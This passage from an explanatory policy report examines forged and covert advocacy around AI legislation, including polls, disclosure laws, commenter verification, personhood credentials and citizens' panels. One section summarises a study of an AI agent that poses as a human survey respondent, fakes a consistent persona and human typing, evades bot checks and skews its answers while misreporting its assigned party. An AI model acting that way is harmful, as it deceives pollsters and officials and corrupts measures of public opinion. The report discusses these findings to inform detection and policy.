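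There is less evidence about legislators, who are free to follow their mail or ignore it. In Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment, state legislators replied to AI-written and human emails at the same rate on three of the six issues, according to Brookings. Some legislators said afterwards that they spot fakes by their lack of local detail or, in small districts, by an unfamiliar name. But a reply is weak evidence that an email influenced a legislator. Much of the dispute over AI concerns bills, such as California's SB 53, so research on agencies is only a partial guide.

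### Can polls settle the question?

A good poll can show whether an official's mail reflects wider opinion, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In the Gallup poll on data centres, 71% of Americans said they would oppose one where they live. A county official who received thousands of letters in favour of a data centre would have reason to ask who had organised them.

Polls are less useful for the details of a law. Judge-Lord notes that many questions in rulemaking have no matching poll question. A poll might show that most people want the government to regulate AI, but not whether they would support a particular testing requirement, which few of them will have heard of.

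Software can also forge answers to online polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that poses as a person taking surveys. It invents a consistent life story to fit an assigned age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human typing errors and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When Westwood told it to favour one political party, it did so but still reported the party affiliation it had been assigned.

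Westwood then calculated that 10 to 52 such fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

So few fake responses were enough because the race was almost tied. Suppose that 710 of 1,000 real people in a poll oppose a data centre and 290 support it. A forger would have to add more than 420 fake supporters to reverse the result. Polls on AI where one side has a large lead are much harder to reverse than polls of a close election, although fewer fakes could still make the lead look narrower. Westwood notes that when a subject has few polls, a single one can strongly influence news coverage.

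It is also unclear how often AI agents get into real polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel, where the company tracks each member's devices and behaviour over time. Westwood acknowledges that a forger would need panel accounts and would have to be selected for the poll. He thinks polls that recruit people by random dialling or from lists of postal addresses are probably immune.

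One of Rothschild's co-authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study Gordon led that looked for AI agents in real survey data. The study's software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that Gordon suspects older, cruder bots produced them.

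Prolific paid for the study and made the detection software. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific has not released the software. In a test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, the false-positive rate could still be about 2%, so the flags at the 12 companies could all be mistakes. The software was also tested on only five known agents, so it might miss one built to stay hidden.

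If the 1% figure is roughly right, forged answers are a small problem for polls on AI now. Even if every fake respondent supported data centres, true opposition of 71% would appear as about 70%. If 16% of answers were forged, it would appear as about 60%, a serious error but still a majority against.

### How much harm is likely?

For forgery and suspicion to distort an AI law, several things have to happen, and researchers have shown only some of them:

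| Step | Shown or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns send officials letters in the names of people who never agreed | Shown | The net neutrality investigation |
| Such letters change an official's decision | Inferred | Nobody has proved that they changed a vote |
| Too much doubt makes honest testimony count for too little | Shown by arithmetic | Nobody has measured the size of the effect among officials |
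| Officials who discover forgeries start to discount genuine letters | Inferred | Brookings predicts it for agencies |
| Private meetings are worth more to companies than comments | Supported for banking rules | Libgober's study of share prices |
| Ignoring letters gives people with private access more influence over AI rules | Inferred | No direct test |

The harm is probably limited. The local ballots on data centres, for example, gave officials a measure of opinion that no letter campaign could fake. Reporters and rival groups also have strong motives to expose hidden sponsors in the AI dispute. Covert campaigns have had little measurable effect on public opinion, and agencies seem to give mass comments little weight. Legislators have a reason to interpret their mail carefully, because they may lose their seats if they misread it badly.

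These safeguards are weaker for some decisions than for others. Voters rarely vote directly on technical questions such as how a company must test its models, and a legislator's position on such a question is unlikely to decide an election. Reporting can also come too late, as it did in the South Coast case.

Even where these safeguards fail, forged letters would matter only if the decision was close. Changing one member's mind would not reverse a ten-to-two vote, but the South Coast board split seven to five. Forged letters are therefore probably most dangerous when a small board or committee is almost evenly divided over a technical AI rule that few voters have heard of and no pollster has asked about. Excess suspicion would do most harm in similar circumstances, because an official with no poll or ballot to consult has to rely more on experts and letter writers.

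## Which remedies curb forged advocacy without shutting out real people?

Laws can require sponsors to reveal themselves, and agencies can require letter writers to prove who they are. Disclosure would reveal that a union had secretly paid a retired driver to write a letter. An identity check would miss the payment, because the driver is who he says he is, but it could catch a letter sent in a stranger's name. Officials need some of each, though both burden honest people.

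### Paid posts in the United States

An American influencer who takes money to praise a face cream has to tell the audience. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires influencers to clearly disclose any "material connection" with the advertiser, including benefits other than money, according to *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a student law review article. This rule mostly doesn't cover political posts, because the FTC makes an exception for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign money, signalled that it would not require disclosure either, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023).

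The Times counted four states with disclosure rules for paid political posts, which apply only to state and local races. Austin (2026), in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*, counted only two, California and Texas.

California's experience suggests that such laws work poorly without quick penalties. The Times found that influencers paid by Katie Porter's campaign for governor had published three TikTok posts with no disclosure. On seven others, the disclosure appeared only in a hidden section for comments flagged as potentially offensive. One influencer said he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. TikTok's ban therefore gave him a reason to hide the disclosure that state law required.

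The state's campaign watchdog can ask a court to order an influencer to disclose a payment, but Austin reports that this can take months. A new bill would let the watchdog fine influencers and the committees that pay them up to $5,000 per violation. The legislature passed it on the last weekend of August, leaving the decision to the governor, according to KALW's *Bill to strengthen penalties against social media influencers advances* (2026). Dustin Torreverde, a content creator, objected that people with small audiences could not afford lawyers. Warning first-time offenders and fining the sponsor more than the influencer would address much of that objection.

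Disclosure makes people less likely to mistake paid support for spontaneous support, and it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 followers, began a video for a candidate for governor with "This is an ad". He thinks his posts still had an effect. But if only honest sponsors label their ads, viewers may trust unlabelled posts more than they should.

These rules would also not cover much of the covert advocacy about AI. The Urban Legend posts about AI, for example, mostly promoted articles, not candidates. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June would cover only people paid by a candidate or a political committee, so a company could still secretly hire influencers to attack AI legislation.

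Middlemen also make sponsors harder to identify. Porter's campaign hired an agency, which then paid 13 creators. The Times could trace those payments because California makes campaigns report what their contractors pay to others. Federal campaigns don't have to report this. A useful label would have to name the original sponsor, since viewers learn very little from the name of a marketing agency.

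Even a label that fully discloses who paid for a post can leave out something important. One woman posted videos for a Senate candidate in which she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan", though records show she lives in Kansas City, Missouri. A "Paid for by the campaign" label would have been true, but viewers would still have thought she lived in Michigan.

### Who paid for the letters?

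Federal law requires lobbyists to report paid contacts with officials, but not money spent getting the public to contact officials. Some states, including Washington and New York, require sponsors of such "grassroots lobbying" campaigns to report their spending. A similar rule covering regional agencies could have revealed who paid for the emails in the South Coast case, which remains the main open question there.

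Reporting rules burden genuine groups. A few neighbours who print leaflets may not know that they have to register, and publishing the names of members or small donors can expose those people to retaliation. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. A sensible law would therefore cover only groups that spend substantial sums, and would require them to name large funders but not members.

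Transformer argues that nonprofits have a greater duty to name their donors if they pass money to super PACs than if they only campaign on issues. That is reasonable for elections, but forged letters to regulators are part of issue campaigns, so a law that exempted issue campaigns would miss most of the cases in which officials were deceived.

Laws against bots are narrower still. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover letters to an air quality board, because they involve neither a sale nor an election.

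A newer California law, SB 1159, deals with letters directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, written by Senator Cabaldon, on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the text, AI systems will not count as "persons" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

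People may still use AI to help them write, including as an aid for a disability, if they contact agencies about as often as an ordinary person would. This protects the union member who asks a chatbot to fix her grammar. But the law would not cover a campaign that put a stranger's name on a template a person wrote. If CiviClick used no AI in the South Coast campaign, as it says, the ban would not have applied even if the company had forged every name.

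### Labels in the European Union

European rules on political advertising cover more than elections. They have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Advertisements must carry a label identifying who paid for them and which election, referendum, or legislative or regulatory process they concern, according to Johansson's *EU Legislation "Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising" (TTPA)*. The rules cover advertisements shown in the EU wherever the sponsor is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). If an American company paid for posts in Europe against an AI law, the posts would probably need a label.

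The rules have also made it harder for some honest groups to be heard. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU, saying the requirements were unworkable. A large company can still hire lobbyists, but a small charity may have relied on cheap online advertisements to reach people. Someone hiding a campaign, meanwhile, is unlikely to label it unless regulators can trace the money.

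The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of label, one that companies must use to make the output of their AI systems detectable as artificial. The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), though the EU had just postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Companies with systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

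Organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must also label them, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. But text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore leave off the label by having an employee approve each article.

These labels could help expose networks of AI-written accounts, but like AI-text detectors, they show at most how someone made a message, not who paid for it.

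### Checking that senders are real

The simplest check is for the agency to email the address on a comment and ask its owner to confirm that they submitted the comment. This exposes a forger who used a stranger's real address, but not one who created the address.

Many real senders won't reply to a request for confirmation. Suppose, as before, that an official receives 10,000 real letters for an AI rule, 4,000 real letters against it and 12,000 forgeries against it. If 60% of the real senders confirm and none of the forgeries pass, she keeps 6,000 letters for the rule and 2,400 against. The ratio is still right, but she has excluded 5,600 real people. If only 40% of supporters confirm, compared with 80% of opponents, the share of letters supporting the rule falls from 71% of all real letters to 56% of those she keeps.

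A fairer system would keep unconfirmed letters and report them separately from those that people confirmed or denied. The agency could also ask for confirmation immediately, while senders still remember what they wrote.

Identity documents are harder to fake, but some people don't have them, and others have good reason not to show them. An engineer who reports a safety problem at her AI company might comment only if she can stay anonymous. In Planning Magazine, Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, warns that fear of data leaks could discourage people from commenting, and suggests asking for a postcode instead. Residents can easily provide one, but so can a forger who looks it up. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and public participation, suggests letting people comment anonymously after someone has validated them.

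Personhood credentials would go further in this direction. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. It would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret key.
3. When the person comments, the phone sends the agency a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
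4. The agency sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns. Other websites see different pseudonyms, so neither they nor the issuer can connect the person's activities.

The agency could then accept one comment per person without learning anyone's name. This would make it much harder for one operator to pose as forty residents with a swarm of AI personas, but it would not show that a commenter lived in the town or believed the comment.

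People could also rent out their credentials. The broadband industry's campaign spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. If renting a credential cost $20, the same money would buy 210,000 comments. That would be a large improvement, but still enough to overwhelm most proceedings.

The evidence for these credentials is mostly theoretical, and enrolment is the hardest part. The best-known attempt, World, scans people's irises to check that they have not joined before. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. Any issuer could also exclude people, so Adler and colleagues favour having several, though one person might then get several credentials.

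| Check | A stranger's name | Forty invented residents | A secretly paid resident | Genuine people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle to block software | Misses it if a person submits the form | Slows the forger down | Misses it | Some people with disabilities |
| Confirmation email | Catches it if the address belongs to the stranger | Misses them if the forger owns the addresses | Misses it | People who overlook the message |
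| Identity document | Usually catches it | Usually catches them | Misses it | People without documents or who need anonymity |
| Personhood credential | May miss it, but limits each operator to one | Catches most of them | Misses it | People who can't or won't enrol |

None of these checks catches the retired driver. The easiest remedy is to ask every commenter whether anyone paid them to write and who supplied the words. A union member could honestly answer that her union supplied the letter. A shill could lie, but making a false statement to the government is riskier than keeping quiet.

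### What American agencies have changed

In its 2021 guidance, the Administrative Conference mostly left agencies to choose their own methods. It suggested using software to group identical comments and said agencies could publish one example of each instead of every copy. It also advised agencies to let people report comments falsely submitted in their names and ask for them to be removed or made anonymous. This gives victims a remedy without checking every commenter, but it only helps people who discover the forgery. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* raises the concern that, under an earlier draft, agencies might treat genuine mass comments as a disruption.

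Before the guidance, the General Services Administration (GSA) had already made some changes when it relaunched Regulations.gov, the main federal site for comments, in February 2021. It added reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, and kept anonymous commenting. It also opened a channel for organisations to submit their supporters' comments in bulk. The GSA checked each organisation's identity so officials could trace a suspicious comment to whoever had sent it. Organisations also had to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real people.

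This approach put most of the burden on organisers, who can bear it more easily than individual citizens. It would have shown investigators where to start, though it would not have stopped a dishonest contractor.

By late 2024, agencies also had better tools for sorting comments. *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (Revesz, 2024) describes an agency that used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Revesz, who then led the White House office that reviews regulations, had also set up a group where agencies could share advice on comments submitted under false names. Grouping copies saves time without excluding anyone, provided the agency still records how many people sent each version.

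The GSA closed the channel for bulk comments on 8 August 2025. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) notes that people could still comment directly on Regulations.gov. Advocacy groups complained that the GSA had given no explanation and that most people would never find the site by themselves. Frontanes's *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (2026), from a company that makes campaign software, describes the substitute, in which supporters copy a prepared comment, follow a link, paste the text and submit it themselves.

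Copying and pasting takes more effort, so a comment sent this way is slightly better evidence that someone cares. Copying and pasting also discourages some real supporters and removes the record of which organisation sent the comment. No published figures show whether forgeries fell after the closure. Reopening the channel, with regular spot checks of the people named, would probably catch more forgers and burden genuine supporters less.

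Congress is considering a stricter rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. As introduced, the bill would also require them to label mass comments and let them publish a single example with a count. A House committee approved an amended version on 22 July, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The vote was 24 to 19 along party lines, according to Legis1.

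The bill's main test would not have solved the problem in the South Coast case, because a human can submit a letter in someone else's name. The label could also make officials discount genuine form letters, even though the bill describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". A more useful label would separate comments that their senders had confirmed from those nobody had checked.

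### Letting researchers see the evidence

Most of these remedies deal with letters to officials. Finding hidden campaigns on social media requires data that only the platforms have, such as login records and copies of deleted accounts. With that data, researchers could expose more sponsors and clear real people whom a detector had wrongly flagged.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to private data for studying serious risks in the EU. The procedure for this began in October 2025. The platforms must also let qualifying researchers use public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing this access. The United States has no comparable federal law, so a researcher studying a purely American campaign about chip exports usually depends on what a platform chooses to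 share.

Giving researchers access to platform data puts users' privacy at risk, because login records can reveal where people live and whom they know. Approved researchers could work on the data inside a secure system and publish only totals, unless they had strong evidence against a particular operator. Platforms should also keep records of the accounts they delete. Researchers could study the South Korean agents' posts only because an archive of old tweets existed. Even full access would rarely show who paid for a campaign, since sponsors seldom pay through the platform.

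### Asking people chosen by lot

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can avoid the problem of forged letters by choosing whom to ask. In a citizens' panel, organisers invite people at random, select a group that resembles the population, and give them time to question experts and discuss the issue. Because the organisers choose the members, a sponsor can't sign up hundreds of fake ones. A panel also includes people who would never write to an agency, so officials are less likely to overlook their views.

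Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and produced nine messages for policymakers, who had no duty to follow them. Sixty people are too few to measure public opinion precisely. If half of them supported a rule, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, even with perfectly random selection. A panel is better at showing which arguments and conditions matter to people once they understand a proposal.

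In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to AI. Most also accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users know about it. A yes-or-no poll could have missed those conditions.

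Meta paid for the forum and had a commercial interest in the answers. The results may still be accurate, but whoever chooses the questions, experts and briefing papers can influence a panel without adding fake members. Organisers should publish all of these and let opposing groups suggest witnesses. Many people decline the invitation, often because of work or childcare, so panels need to pay members and cover their costs. A panel is too slow and expensive for most rules, but it could suit a major AI law if officials have reason to doubt that the messages they receive about it are genuine.

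### A standard for accusers

Most accusations of shilling come from reporters, rivals and other users, and no official reviews them first. Suppose a journalist notices that 300 letters against an AI testing bill share a paragraph, and suspects that a chip company arranged them. If she calls them astroturf without giving her evidence, nobody can check the claim, and up to 300 genuine people come under suspicion.

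She should say exactly what she thinks someone hid, for example that the company paid a particular firm to collect the letters and that the firm hid this from legislators, and she needs evidence for each part. An invoice would show the payment, and denials from the people named would suggest forgery, but the shared paragraph proves neither. Johnston drew that distinction when he reported the matching posts against the chip bill, while O'Leary accused the Utah groups without evidence.

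The journalist should also look for innocent explanations. A trade association may have sent its members a template, or the writers may have copied a newspaper article. Calling twenty of the writers would be a good start. If software flags the letters as similar or AI-written, that is a reason to make the calls, but it can't replace them because detectors are often wrong about real people.

Anyone she plans to accuse needs a fair chance to reply. Johnston's overnight deadline for the chip bill story was too short. Two or three working days would be fairer, unless a vote is about to happen. If the accusation turns out to be wrong, she should correct it as prominently as she made it. O'Leary's admission on Instagram was unlikely to reach everyone who had heard his claim on television.

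This standard mainly protects genuine advocates and puts the burden of proof on accusers. Small watchdogs can't demand bank records, so some hidden sponsors won't be exposed. Watchdogs can still ask publicly who paid for a campaign, which takes much less evidence than naming a sponsor.

Even after an accusation is proven, legislators need to evaluate the argument. If the 300 letters warned that the tests would cost every small company $2 million, an invoice from the chip company would show that the letters were poor evidence of public opposition, but legislators would still have to find out what the tests cost.
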